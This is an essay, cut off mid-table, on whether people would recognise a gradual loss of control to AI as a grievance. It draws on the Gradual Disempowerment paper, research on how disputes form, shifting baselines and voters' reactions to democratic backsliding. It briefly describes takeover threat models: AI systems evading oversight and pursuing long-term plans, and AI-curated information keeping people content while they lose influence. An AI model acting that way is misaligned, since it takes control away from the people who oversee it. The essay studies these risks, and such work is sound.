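# Whether the Public Would Recognize a Loss of Control to AI as a Grievance

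## What a loss of control to AI could look like to ordinary people

A loss of control to AI means that people can no longer correct, redirect or stop the AI systems that shape their society. Most research on the subject deals with how this could happen and how to prevent it, and less deals with how the public would respond. Mass resistance normally starts from a grievance, which is a harm that people perceive, blame on someone and believe someone could put right. In some scenarios, people would have little cause to form one. If AI systems gained control slowly, while people stayed comfortable and learned about the world mainly through those systems, people might never feel wronged. Other observers expect people to notice early and resist strongly, first over jobs and then over power.

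### An ordinary day

Ruth, an invented character, is 58 and lives in a rich country some years from now. She assessed insurance claims until her employer gave the work to software, and she now lives on a public dividend that pays more than her old salary. One morning she listens to a news briefing that her AI assistant has put together from sources she never visits. Every item in it is true. The clinic's system then brings her knee operation forward by a week. The city plans to cut her bus route, so she asks the assistant to object, and it writes a better letter than she would have. The city's own system processes her letter along with several thousand others, most of them also written by assistants, and gives the council a one-page summary with a recommendation. The council follows it. Councillors last overrode the system six years ago, and the budget went badly wrong. By four o'clock that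 afternoon Ruth has a courteous explanation of why the route must go and an offer of cheap taxi rides, which suit her better anyway. Next spring she will vote in an honest election for a candidate who will take advice from similar software.

Ruth would not feel harmed by anything that happened that day. Yet if she and her neighbors wanted the city run differently, they would struggle to work out whom to ask. The officials who understood the bus network have retired. The council cannot check the system's analysis without a second AI system, and the national government, which relies on taxes from AI companies, loses little if people like Ruth are unhappy.

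Much of Ruth's news, work and dealings with institutions reaches her through AI systems that select, summarize or decide. This mediation alone is not a loss of control. A patient whose clinic schedules by software has lost nothing important if the clinic can switch the software off. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. They say people might live through it in material prosperity. Delegation does not amount to disempowerment, they argue, as long as people keep effective decision rights, can replace the system and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. Ruth's city has all of these on paper, but it may no longer be able to use them.

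### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

Many discussions of lost control are about a more dramatic event. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment, treats loss of control as a hypothesized risk in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining it is costly or worse, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The legal blog Inside Privacy, also citing the report, writes that this may happen if systems become able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. In Ruth's city, no system has escaped human control, and each does roughly the job somebody bought it for.

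In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the possibility that people lose influence through many small handovers to AI, with nobody seizing power at any point. In a sudden takeover, by contrast, AI systems outmaneuver people and institutions after a jump in capability or a coordinated betrayal. Earlier versions of the gradual scenario include the "slow-rolling catastrophe" that the AI researcher Paul Christiano sketched in 2019. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* forecasts that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social life, the economy and decision-making, but there is no past case to check this against.

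### Why societies serve people, and how AI could change that

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do mainly because these systems cannot run without people. People also steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy.

People and the economy depend on each other. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product, and payment for labor has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Most people earn money by doing work that somebody needs and spend it on things they want, so firms have to make those things to earn revenue. Someone in a rich city can reliably buy a coffee because growers, shippers and baristas each had their own reasons to get it to her, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work.

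States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, attribute responsive government largely to that need. They point out that even a totalitarian regime must staff its security forces with people, who may refuse an order. Culture, which they define broadly as beliefs, practices, values and media, also needs people to sustain it and pass it on. An ideology that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community, which roughly limits the harm it can do.

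AI could remove the need for people in all these places. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left workers to move into others. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum to do. AI systems can increasingly do both. Once they perform nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps human oversight will be at a disadvantage to one that does not, and a state that relies on human administrators or soldiers will fall behind its rivals. Employers and students stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which speeds up the replacement before the machines are fully ready. People and institutions following their own local incentives are enough to cause all this, even if no AI system plots anything.

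As wages disappear, people lose the purchasing power that made firms cater to them. A government that taxes AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or give them a say. Automated policing and surveillance make it less reliant on officers who might refuse orders, and could let it predict and shut down unrest. In culture, AI systems that write, recommend and interpret begin to determine which ideas survive, and ideas no longer need healthy human communities to spread.

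The state can regulate the market, and public opinion can discipline the state, but Kulveit and colleagues think the links between the three systems can just as easily spread damage. The tobacco industry spent decades using its economic power to influence both policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people with AI would have the same incentive. Fixing a problem in one system can also make people more vulnerable in another. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it repairs household finances, but citizens who once funded the state now depend on it. The state therefore gains economic leverage over them just as it needs them less.

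Every step of this argument is conditional, and the first assumes a degree of automation that no economy has reached. The paper's closest thing to a test is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and so can act more independently of its citizens. Rentier states are fair evidence for the link between taxes and representation, but weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because people still staff their armies and ministries. The claim that dependence on people holds everything else in place rests more on reasoning than on observation. Kulveit and colleagues partly concede this when they write that nobody has ever seen that dependence absent.

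### Relative and absolute disempowerment

How a loss of control to AI would feel to people depends on how far it goes. Under relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth, but their share of influence over the economy, culture and state shrinks. Under absolute disempowerment, they lose influence and also struggle to meet their own needs.

Ruth lives in the relative version of a loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which labor's share of output tends toward zero and people live on capital income, redistribution or a universal basic income. Output grows quickly, but more and more of it serves AI operations, for example as vast computing infrastructure, and AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. Government may look better than before, with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services. Elections continue, but politicians ask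 AI systems what to pass, how to draft it and even what the existing law is. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural situation to that of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and networks are in some ways more vibrant than ever, helped by modern tools, but who remain marginal within the states they live in.

In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though the economy is rich on paper. Markets stop supplying resource-intensive goods that only people want. People can no longer follow the law without a machine's help. Some comforts might survive, since entertainment and simulated company would cost little to produce, but people who cannot afford food or housing know that something is wrong.

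Kulveit and colleagues write that in the relative case, growth and apparent prosperity could mask "the underlying shift in economic power". This is partly because gross domestic product, crime rates and waiting times measure how much a society produces and how well its services run, and all of them could improve while people's ability to change course declined. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose new indicators, including the AI share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it.

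### "Wouldn't humans notice?"

The authors ask, "Still, wouldn't humans notice what's happening and coordinate to stop it?" They answer "Not necessarily", because "pressures on each societal system bleed into the others". People might try to protect their economic position through the state and cultural attitudes, but companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and so grow wealthier still. AI might also give states unprecedented influence over culture and behavior, making it harder for people to coordinate.

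This explains why people might fail to stop the change, but it doesn't show that they would fail to notice it. They could see every step, resent it bitterly and still be unable to stop it, and they would then have a grievance.

Besides the masking effect of prosperity, Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-driven government to become harder for citizens to understand or criticize, and they warn of harms that we "cannot easily conceptualize or even recognize in advance". But people may still recognize such harms when they arrive. The paper also observes that societies took decades to grow wary of mass spam, online radicalization and addictive social media, and its authors fear that AI will bring subtler dangers faster than people can adapt. Societies did eventually grow wary, however, so the precedent also suggests that people could come to recognize harms from AI.

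### Three conditions

Whether the public would fail to notice a loss of control depends on three conditions holding at once. The change has to be gradual, so that no day stands out from the one before. People have to remain comfortable, because hardship would lead them to look for a cause. And they have to rely on selected evidence, meaning information chosen by a party with an interest in what they conclude, even if each item is true. Ruth's briefing would count as selected evidence if her assistant, or the company behind it, had a stake in her staying content, but not if the briefing merely saved her time.

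People would recognize a sudden takeover as a harm because they could point to an event, and an impoverishing one because they would be short of food, so the risk of an unrecognized grievance lies elsewhere. This excludes much of what people fear from AI, and possibly the later stages of gradual disempowerment. "Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, includes a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the first phase of automation and then collapse before automation is complete. If incomes followed that path and nobody made up the loss, people would stop being comfortable partway through. Kulveit and colleagues also think disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction. People would surely perceive a harm well before that, though perhaps only after strikes, taxes and protest had stopped giving them any leverage.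 The comfortable years matter because objecting might still work then.

### How much already passes through AI in 2026

According to 2026 survey data, people constantly encounter AI when they look for information but seldom turn to it for news. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, including Argentina, Japan and the United States. Simon (2026) summarizes its main findings in *AI is becoming an information gateway*. The earlier figures for weekly use come from *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report.

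| Share of respondents who | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| use generative AI weekly | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| used it in the past week to get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| use it for news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

Many people also come across AI without seeking it out. In the same research, 57% had seen or engaged with AI-generated answers or summaries in the previous week, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes, based on a Pew Research Center survey that August. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year. Eddy cautions that the summaries may have become more common, people may have become better at noticing them, or both.

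Most people therefore do not yet use AI the way Ruth does for her breakfast briefing, but their reasons for using it fit her story. Simon found that 64% cited faster and easier answers as a main reason, while only 21% said they got more reliable information from AI than from other sources. Among people who used AI for news, 72% trusted what they got. People who use AI for information also say they visit news sites less, and search engines even less, so they have fewer chances to compare its answers with other sources.

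Work and public services are harder to capture in a survey of this kind. Only 14% of Simon's respondents had used an AI agent, software that carries out tasks for a person, for a real task in the previous week, and 67% had not used one at all. But these figures cover only the agents that respondents ran themselves. Kulveit and colleagues note that automated systems already make some choices in trading, logistics and product recommendation, and that AI already drafts contracts and analyzes legal documents. People affected by such a system may have no way of knowing that it was used, and so be unable to report it in a survey.

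## What turns a harm into a grievance

Courts hear about only a small fraction of the wrongs that people suffer. Around 1980, American researchers in the sociology of law began asking what happened to the rest. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) traced the steps by which a harm becomes a legal dispute or, more often, fails to. Its examples were cancer, lung disease and unfair loans, but the same steps apply to someone like Ruth, who has lost influence over her city without minding.

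### Naming, blaming and claiming

Felstiner and colleagues imagine a population living downwind of a nuclear test site. Radiation has given some of these people cancer, and some of the sick do not know they are ill. They have an unperceived injury, and they will not seek compensation until they find out about it. Felstiner and colleagues call coming to see an experience as an injury "naming". They would want to know whether the people who found out differed from those who did not in class, schooling, work or social networks, and whether those responsible for the radiation had manipulated the information.

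Naming a harm does not always require new facts. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation knew they had trouble breathing, but they took it for granted as a normal result of ten years in the job. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and grounds for compensation, only once they began to see their breathlessness as a problem. Ruth could likewise know exactly how her city makes its decisions and still regard this as ordinary.

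Blaming means attributing a perceived injury to the fault of a person or organization. A shipyard worker does this when he holds his employer, or the company that made the insulation, responsible for his illness. He has a grievance if he also believes that someone could do something about it. The remedy may be politically far-fetched, because the definition depends on what he believes. Claiming means voicing the grievance to the party he holds responsible and asking for a remedy. If that party refuses, stalls or offers less than he asked for, the two have a dispute.

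People do not always go through these steps in order. *The antecedents of disputes* (Kritzer, 2011), a review of the later research, cites work by Sally Lloyd-Bostock suggesting that people sometimes decide to seek compensation first and settle on someone to blame afterwards. One person's successful claim can also set off naming and blaming in others. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television program in which a woman talked about winning damages from the police, who had strip-searched her over a routine traffic citation. Hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. They had known what happened to them, but many had apparently felt ashamed until they heard that someone had won.

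A remedy can also reduce what people feel entitled to. Around 1900, American workers demanded radical improvements in industrial safety. Employers resisted, and workers instead got a system that compensated them for injuries. Felstiner and colleagues suggest that this system may have helped persuade workers to leave safety to their employers and give up claims to control the workplace. Ruth's public dividend could have a similar effect, since it makes up for her lost salary but gives her no say in anything.

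In *Social Psychology and the Emergence of Disputes*, Coates and Penrod (1981) looked for psychological reasons why people stop partway between a harm and a dispute. Whether people feel injured depends partly on whether they see themselves as worse off than before or than people like them, a feeling psychologists call relative deprivation. Victims of accidents and violence often blame themselves, perhaps because this lets them believe they can prevent it from happening again. Some people drop a problem because they cannot work out who caused it, although others settle on an explanation based on very little evidence.

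Whether people complain also depends on how lasting the cause seems. Someone with a noisy neighbor may put up with the parties if they look like a passing phase, and may despair or move away if they look permanent. Coates and Penrod expect people to complain most when the trouble seems likely to go on unless somebody steps in. By the same reasoning, people would be slow to object to AI in government if they thought of it as a trial that would soon end, or as a permanent part of modern life. This is a prediction from theory, and Coates and Penrod acknowledge that much of the research behind it took place in artificial laboratory settings.

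### Why unperceived injuries are hard to count

Researchers have to define an injury before they can count unperceived ones. Felstiner and colleagues define an injurious experience as one that the person who undergoes it disvalues. This definition works well enough for cancer, because almost anyone with an undetected tumor would be upset to learn of it. Ruth's case is less clear. If someone showed her how little influence she had left, she might be appalled, or she might not mind. Counting her as injured imposes the researcher's definition on her, but a researcher who leaves the judgment to Ruth will record no injury.

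It is also hard to identify people who don't know they have been harmed without changing what they think. To learn why some shipyard workers know they have asbestosis and others don't, a researcher has to separate the sick workers who are unaware of it from the healthy ones. But asking about symptoms can make people notice them, and may even affect how ill they are. Felstiner and colleagues expect this to be even harder when the injury is purely psychological, such as a personal slight. Asking Ruth whether she still has a say in how the city is run could prompt her to consider the question for the first time.

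Researchers can sometimes get around this with records. Loan documents show which house buyers signed unfair contracts, whether or not the buyers realize it. Kritzer describes studies that used hospital records to identify patients injured during treatment and then checked whether those patients had made claims. Population figures can help too. Felstiner and colleagues suppose that 30% of people exposed to a certain level of radiation will develop cancer, and that only 10% of the group know they are sick. If schooling has no effect on who gets cancer, but the 10% who know have more schooling on average than the rest of the group, then schooling probably helps people find out that they are sick.

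All of these methods need a measure of the harm that does not depend on the victim's awareness. Doctors can examine a shipyard worker's lungs, but nobody has an equivalent test for lost influence. The indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, would show how much influence people had handed over, but not whether they could still take it back or which of them had lost something they would have wanted to keep.

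### What surveys have measured

Felstiner and colleagues write that most potential disputes end early, when people don't see an experience as harmful, don't blame anyone, or complain only to friends. The best-known figures come from Miller and Sarat's *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1981). In January 1980 they surveyed about 1,000 households by telephone in each of five US federal court districts, asking about problems from the previous three years, mostly ones involving at least $1,000. About 42% of households reported at least one grievance.

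| Out of every 1,000 grievances | All types | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| People made a claim | 718 | 294 |
| The claim led to a dispute | 449 | 216 |
| Someone used a lawyer | 103 | 29 |
| The dispute reached a court | 50 | 8 |

Most people with a serious grievance took it to the party they blamed, with discrimination the main exception. Miller and Sarat suggest that someone refused a job may find it easier to keep looking, may fear a reputation as a troublemaker, or may be unsure whether the law covers the case. A grievance about losing influence to AI would probably resemble discrimination more than a complaint about a faulty car, since the harm is hard to prove and an institution holds most of the evidence. But this is a guess from analogy, and Kritzer found that the type of problem is the best predictor of whether people seek redress.

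The figures do not show how often people fail to notice a harm, because they cover only problems people had already noticed. Miller and Sarat asked people to recall their problems, so they could not separate noticing an injury from blaming someone for it, or count injuries that nobody had noticed. Kritzer observes that later studies also start from problems people already perceive, and that few researchers have studied blame.

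Hazel Genn's study of legal problems in England, which Kritzer also reviews, found that only about one person in twenty took no action over a problem. But Genn had first excluded as trivial any problem that people ignored because they thought it unimportant, so the study would have left out a person who doesn't mind losing influence.

### Fear, discontent and hidden grievances

Someone who worries that AI will take control in ten years has a fear rather than a grievance, because she has not yet suffered the harm. People can still act on fear, as residents do when they oppose a planned incinerator, so resistance to AI could begin before anyone feels injured. Her fear becomes a grievance if she already feels wronged, for instance because a company is exposing her to a danger it could avoid. If she only fears a dramatic event, her fear may fade when the event doesn't happen, even while people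 continue to lose control slowly.

General discontent is also not a grievance. Felstiner and colleagues exclude mere wishes and complaints against no one in particular, such as those about the weather and perhaps inflation. A person who says that nobody listens to ordinary people anymore may be describing a loss of control accurately, but he has nobody to make demands of until he holds somebody responsible. The definition also excludes resignation, in which people see the harm and its cause but expect no remedy.

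A hidden grievance is one that people keep to themselves. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used hidden grievances to explain why some revolutions surprise almost everyone. In a study from September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, the CIA judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, was still privately telling associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

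Kuran's explanation is that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. He places political positions on a scale from 0, the government's program, to 1, the opposition's. A person with private preference *x* who publicly supports position *y* gets the payoff

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is the social reward for taking that side in public, and it grows with the share of society already on that side. N is the satisfaction of being true to oneself, and it shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. The formula omits the benefits of the revolution because one person's choice makes almost no difference to whether it succeeds.

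When few people openly oppose the government, R favors staying loyal, and many people who privately want change will profess support. Suppose a minor event then makes the opposition look slightly larger. Those who most dislike pretending switch sides, which raises the reward for joining them, so people who dislike it somewhat less switch too. A government can lose its public support very quickly this way, even though hardly anyone has changed their mind about it.

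The political scientist James C. Scott used the term "hidden transcripts" for dissent that people hide from those in power. According to Diggit Magazine's *Hidden transcripts*, such dissent surfaces during conflicts.

People who don't perceive an injury have no hidden anger about it to reveal. Ruth's city would look equally calm from the outside whether her neighbors were secretly furious or had never felt injured. If they were furious, one public protest might bring thousands of them into the street. Otherwise the protest would puzzle them, and somebody would have to persuade them before they joined.

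A list experiment can partly distinguish people who hide a grievance from people who don't have one. People in one group report how many of several harmless statements they agree with, and a second group does the same with one sensitive statement added. The difference between the average counts gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit to it individually. The method can reveal opinions that people are hiding, but not injuries they have never noticed. According to *In Search of Self-Censorship*, evidence of preference falsification in authoritarian states is limited, and a list experiment on Vladimir Putin's popularity by Frye and colleagues found little of it. A public's apparent contentment may therefore be real.

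A hidden grievance could also become an unperceived injury over time. If parents never mention that the council used to answer to residents, their children may not know that it did. Scott, whom the anarchist think tank C4SS quotes, rejected the idea that people who hate the present automatically accept it as natural because they know of no alternative. His point is a good reason to doubt that controlling information could pacify miserable people, but it applies less to people who don't hate the present.

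### The argument as premises

The argument that the public would never resist a slow loss of control to AI rests on five premises:

1. The steps by which people lose control are too small for them to notice.
2. Comfortable people do not feel lost influence as an injury.
3. People learn about their society mainly from selected evidence.
4. People do not trace the harms they do feel to AI.
5. Nobody who notices can make the rest see.
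6. So no widespread grievance forms, and there is no resistance to coordinate.

The conclusion may hold even if one of the premises is false. If people did notice the change, they might still not mind it. If they minded, they might blame immigrants, a political party or their own lack of effort. Selected evidence could help prevent a grievance at every stage, by hiding the change, making it look harmless or pointing to another culprit. But the conclusion covers most of a population over many years, so the selection of evidence would have to keep working despite leaks, rival sources and people's own experience.

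The conclusion is compatible with social unrest. People who lost their jobs to software and blamed foreign workers would have a strong grievance and might march about it, but their demands would leave the AI systems in place. The argument also omits the belief that something can be done, which Felstiner and colleagues include in their definition of a grievance. People who felt injured and blamed the right company might still lack that belief. Fear can also move people to act, so some people might resist AI even in a society with no grievance about it.

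### A worked example

The following invented numbers show how a widespread change could leave few people with a grievance, even if no single stage stopped nearly everyone. Suppose 1,000 people have lost influence to AI.

| Stage | Share who pass | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the change | 60% | 600 |
| Feel injured by it | 50% of those | 300 |
| Blame AI or its operators | 40% of those | 120 |
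| Think someone could remedy it | 50% of those | 60 |

Most of the 1,000 people notice the change, but only 60, or 6%, end up with a grievance. If these 60 behaved like Miller and Sarat's respondents, about 43 would take their complaint to the party they blamed. At the respondents' rate for discrimination grievances, about 18 would.

Improving a single stage could raise the number of people with a grievance to at most 150 of the 1,000. That would happen if everyone who felt injured blamed AI or its operators and nothing else changed. If a public information campaign instead made all 1,000 notice the change, 100 would have a grievance. If only 5% of those who felt injured blamed AI or its operators, and the other rates stayed the same, the number would be 7 or 8. Moderate improvement at every stage would have a much larger effect than any single improvement, with an 80% pass rate throughout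 leaving about 410 people with a grievance.

Six percent may still be enough people to matter. In a country with 100 million adults, it would be six million people. According to resource mobilization theory, a movement's success depends more on organization and money than on how many people are aggrieved.

The percentages in the table apply only to people who passed the stage before, but pollsters usually ask everyone every question. Suppose that, of all 1,000 people, 60% notice the change, 50% feel injured, 40% blame AI or its operators and 50% think a remedy is possible. If the answers were unrelated, 60 people would again say yes to all four questions. If the same people tended to say yes each time, the total could be as high as 400, because only 400 people blame AI or its operators. It could also be zero, if nobody who blamed them thought a remedy was possible. Readers can therefore learn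 little from four separate poll results about how many people have a grievance unless the pollster also reports how the answers overlap.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 follow public affairs closely and 90% of them say yes to each question, while the other 800 say yes less often, so that the overall percentages stay the same. If the answers are otherwise unrelated, about 150 people have a grievance, about 131 of them in the attentive 200. Those 131 could easily find one another and might organize well. Only about 18 of the other 800 would have a grievance, so most of that group would seldom hear a grievance from someone like themselves.

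## Whether people notice gradual change

The argument that the public would never resist assumes that people lose control in steps too small to notice. Parents rarely notice their own child growing, but a visiting aunt does. Whether a city's residents could overlook the spread of AI in the same way depends partly on what they compare the present with. Researchers have studied how people respond to gradual change in other settings, including weather, cheating and attacks on democracy.

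### Shifting baselines

A shifting baseline occurs when people's sense of what is normal drifts toward what they have experienced recently. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly made the idea well known in 1995. He argued that each generation in his field took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural level, so the profession lost track of how far stocks had fallen. The same drift can happen within one person's life.

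Suppose AI systems make 10% of the consequential decisions in Ruth's city, and their share rises by 3 percentage points a year. Suppose also that residents compare each year with the average of the previous five.

| Year | AI share of decisions | Average of previous five years | Gap residents see | Change since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 16% | 9 points | 15 points |
| 10 | 40% | 31% | 9 points | 30 points |
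| 15 | 55% | 46% | 9 points | 45 points |
| 20 | 70% | 61% | 9 points | 60 points |

After 20 years the AI share has risen by 60 points, but residents still see a gap of 9. The size of the gap follows from a simple rule:

perceived gap = yearly change × average age of the memories used for comparison

The five previous years are on average three years old, and 3 × 3 = 9.

Residents in this example could object to the 9-point gap in year 5, and some might. But the gap is the same size in year 20, so anyone who tolerated it in year 5 would see nothing worse. The gap widens only if the change speeds up. If the pace doubled to 6 points a year, the gap would reach 18 points within five years. If the change stopped, the gap would close within five years, even though AI systems kept every decision they had gained. A city that had finished handing over control would therefore seem more normal to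 its residents than one halfway through.

The example leaves out factors that would make the change easier or harder to notice. An older resident may remember year 0 clearly, and a newspaper could print the original figure beside the current one. But residents would have to know the AI share to compare it with anything, and the share would probably vary from year to year, so a 9-point gap might look like an ordinary fluctuation.

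### How quickly people get used to unusual weather

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly people's sense of normal temperatures shifts. The study used 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million users posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, the researchers counted the tweets that contained weather words and compared the counts with local temperature records going back to 1981. Because some places and seasons had warmed or cooled more than others, they could compare how people reacted to unusual temperatures when these were new and after several years of them.

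People tweeted more about weather that was unusual for the place and time of year. When unusual cold came back year after year, the extra tweets faded and were gone after about five years. Unusual heat became unremarkable even faster, although the estimates for heat are less precise. The pattern fits people judging weather against a baseline of the previous two to eight years, with the weather two to four years earlier counting most.

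People might have tweeted less about the weather because they had adapted to it, for example by buying warmer coats or air conditioners. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures.

The researchers then applied the same moving baseline to climate projections for a high-emissions future. In these projections, the United States becomes far hotter over the century than it was in 1981–2010, but the average year is only slightly warmer than people expect, and 26% of years are cooler than they expect. Rising temperatures alone might therefore never convince people that anything had changed.

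If Ruth's neighbors gave equal weight to each year from two to eight years ago, their memories would be five years old on average, and they would see a gap of 15 points instead of 9. The actual gap would be somewhat smaller, because they give more weight to recent years. Either way, the gap would stay roughly constant while the total change grew.

The number of tweets reflects what people think is worth mentioning, not what they know. Someone who no longer tweets about mild winters may be well aware of climate change, because scientists keep long temperature records and publicize them. The study also covered only ordinary temperatures. Moore and colleagues suggest people may be slower to get used to storms, droughts, wildfires and floods. The equivalent for AI might be a week in which the city's systems stopped working, which would show everyone how much depended on them.

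The result for mood resembles the case of the shipyard workers who took their breathlessness for granted. People can keep suffering from something after they stop seeing it as unusual. But heat affects the body whatever people think about it, and losing influence may not cause comparable discomfort. If it doesn't, Ruth's neighbors would have even less to remind them that something had changed.

### Why yes-or-no records look like sudden change

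The same slow trend can look gradual or abrupt depending on how it is recorded. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Some participants saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, while others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs, and the two graphs in each pair had equally strong trends.

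Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much climate change had affected the town. The average was 7.5 among those who saw the lake's freezing record and 6.6 among those who saw the temperatures, a moderate difference of 0.40 standard deviations (*d* = 0.40). People who saw the freezing record even thought the temperature had risen more than people who saw the temperatures did. A later experiment with records from five real lakes produced a similar result.

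Liu and colleagues suspected that the freezing record gave people the impression of a sudden break. In another experiment, they asked 398 participants whether the data contained a changepoint, a moment when the pattern shifts sharply. None of the graphs had one, because the researchers had given them all a steady rate of change. Yet 73% of those who saw the lake graph reported a changepoint, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph. Participants who reported one also rated the effect of climate change higher.

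To explain the impression, the researchers calculated where an ideal statistician would place a break in each series. If δ is the year of the break and *X* is the data, Bayes' rule gives

P(δ = i | X) ∝ P(X | δ = i) × P(δ = i)

The statistician starts by treating every year as equally likely to contain the break, so the answer depends on how well the data fit one pattern before year *i* and a different pattern after it. For temperatures, each pattern is an average with some scatter around it. A slow rise can look like part of that scatter, so no year stands out. For the lake, each pattern is a probability of freezing. A run of mostly frozen winters followed by a run of mostly unfrozen ones looks like a change in that probability, and the likely dates cluster around a few years. When the researchers set the calculation to assume much less scatter in the temperatures than there really was,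 sharper breaks appeared in them too.

The explanation may be partly emotional as well as statistical. Losing the chance to skate on a lake that no longer freezes may upset people more than a rising line on a graph. In another experiment, emotional wording made a difference when the trend was unclear, but little when it was obvious.

A graph of AI's share of decisions in Ruth's city would look like the temperature record, but a chart of whether the council overrode its system each year could look more like the lake record. The councillors last overrode it six years ago, and a resident who saw six blank years in a row might well conclude that something had ended. Someone would first have to keep and publish the record, and residents would need to look at many years at once, as Liu's participants did when they saw eight decades of data in a study lasting about two minutes. Liu and colleagues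 do not know whether the effect would last if people saw such charts repeatedly, or lived through the changes one year at a time.

Most participants who saw the temperature graph, which showed gradual change in its least striking form, still thought that climate change had affected the town substantially. This also complicates the premise, because people may have little trouble recognizing a slow trend once somebody has graphed it for them.

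### Cheating by small degrees

For years, the best-known experiment on gradual wrongdoing supported the premise directly. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, had people act as watchdogs over estimates of the money in a jar of pennies, which held about $10. Watchdogs received 4% of any estimate they approved, but there was a one-in-ten chance of a check, and a $5 penalty if a checked estimate they had approved was more than 10% off. This gave them a reason to accept inflated estimates, much as an auditor has a reason to please a client.

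One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to about $14. For the other group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14. After that, both groups judged identical estimates. According to the paper, watchdogs in the gradual group approved 52% of them, compared with 24% in the abrupt group. In a second experiment, people who had seen the gradual rise also guessed higher themselves, averaging $11.14 against $10.23, which suggested that their judgment had shifted.

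These findings are no longer good evidence. Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He was posting on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers. He said he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original result. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies and that he never had access to the raw data.

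Harvard stripped Gino of tenure in May 2025 (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). The university's investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in at least four studies between 2012 and 2020, according to Particle.news (*Harvard Revokes Francesca Gino's Tenure Over Data Manipulation Allegations*). Gino told Byrne that she "did not commit any academic misconduct" (*After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, 2025). The penny-jar paper predates those studies, so its failed replication is the better reason to set its result aside. People may still tolerate gradual wrongdoing more than sudden wrongdoing, but the penny-jar study does not show that they do.

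### Voters and step-by-step attacks on democracy

Elected leaders who weaken democracy today often do so in stages, for example by changing the courts first and the election rules later. Political scientists call this democratic backsliding. It is a closer analogy to a loss of control to AI than weather is, because it concerns power and elections continue throughout.

Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, found that most people do respond to such a series of steps. In January 2024, he asked 4,234 American adults to imagine a governor of their state who shared their party and their views on taxes, schools, immigration and marijuana. (For independents, he chose the governor's party at random.) Participants read about six actions by this governor, set three months apart in the story, and after each one said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election, which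 some US states allow before a term ends.

Three of the four groups read about six actions that all weakened democracy. The mildest barred election officials from accepting money from nonpartisan charities that help run elections. The most severe was a proposal to abolish the bipartisan election commission so that the governor's party could control elections more tightly. One group saw these actions from mildest to most severe, another from most severe to mildest, and another in a mixed order. The fourth group read about a governor who took six controversial but democratic actions, such as vetoing a bill or delaying a budget.

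Yeung compared how quickly people turned against the governor by means of a hazard ratio. At each step, the hazard is the chance that someone who has not yet voted for removal will do so now. His model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β)

where h₀ is the hazard for the merely controversial governor and exp(β) is the hazard ratio for a given order of events. The model also adjusts for respondents' age, sex, race, education, party and ideology. For the group that saw the mildest action first, β was 0.315, which gives a ratio of 1.37. People in that group were 37% more likely to turn against the governor at any given step than people in the comparison group.

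| Order of actions | Hazard ratio | Never voted for removal |
|---|---|---|
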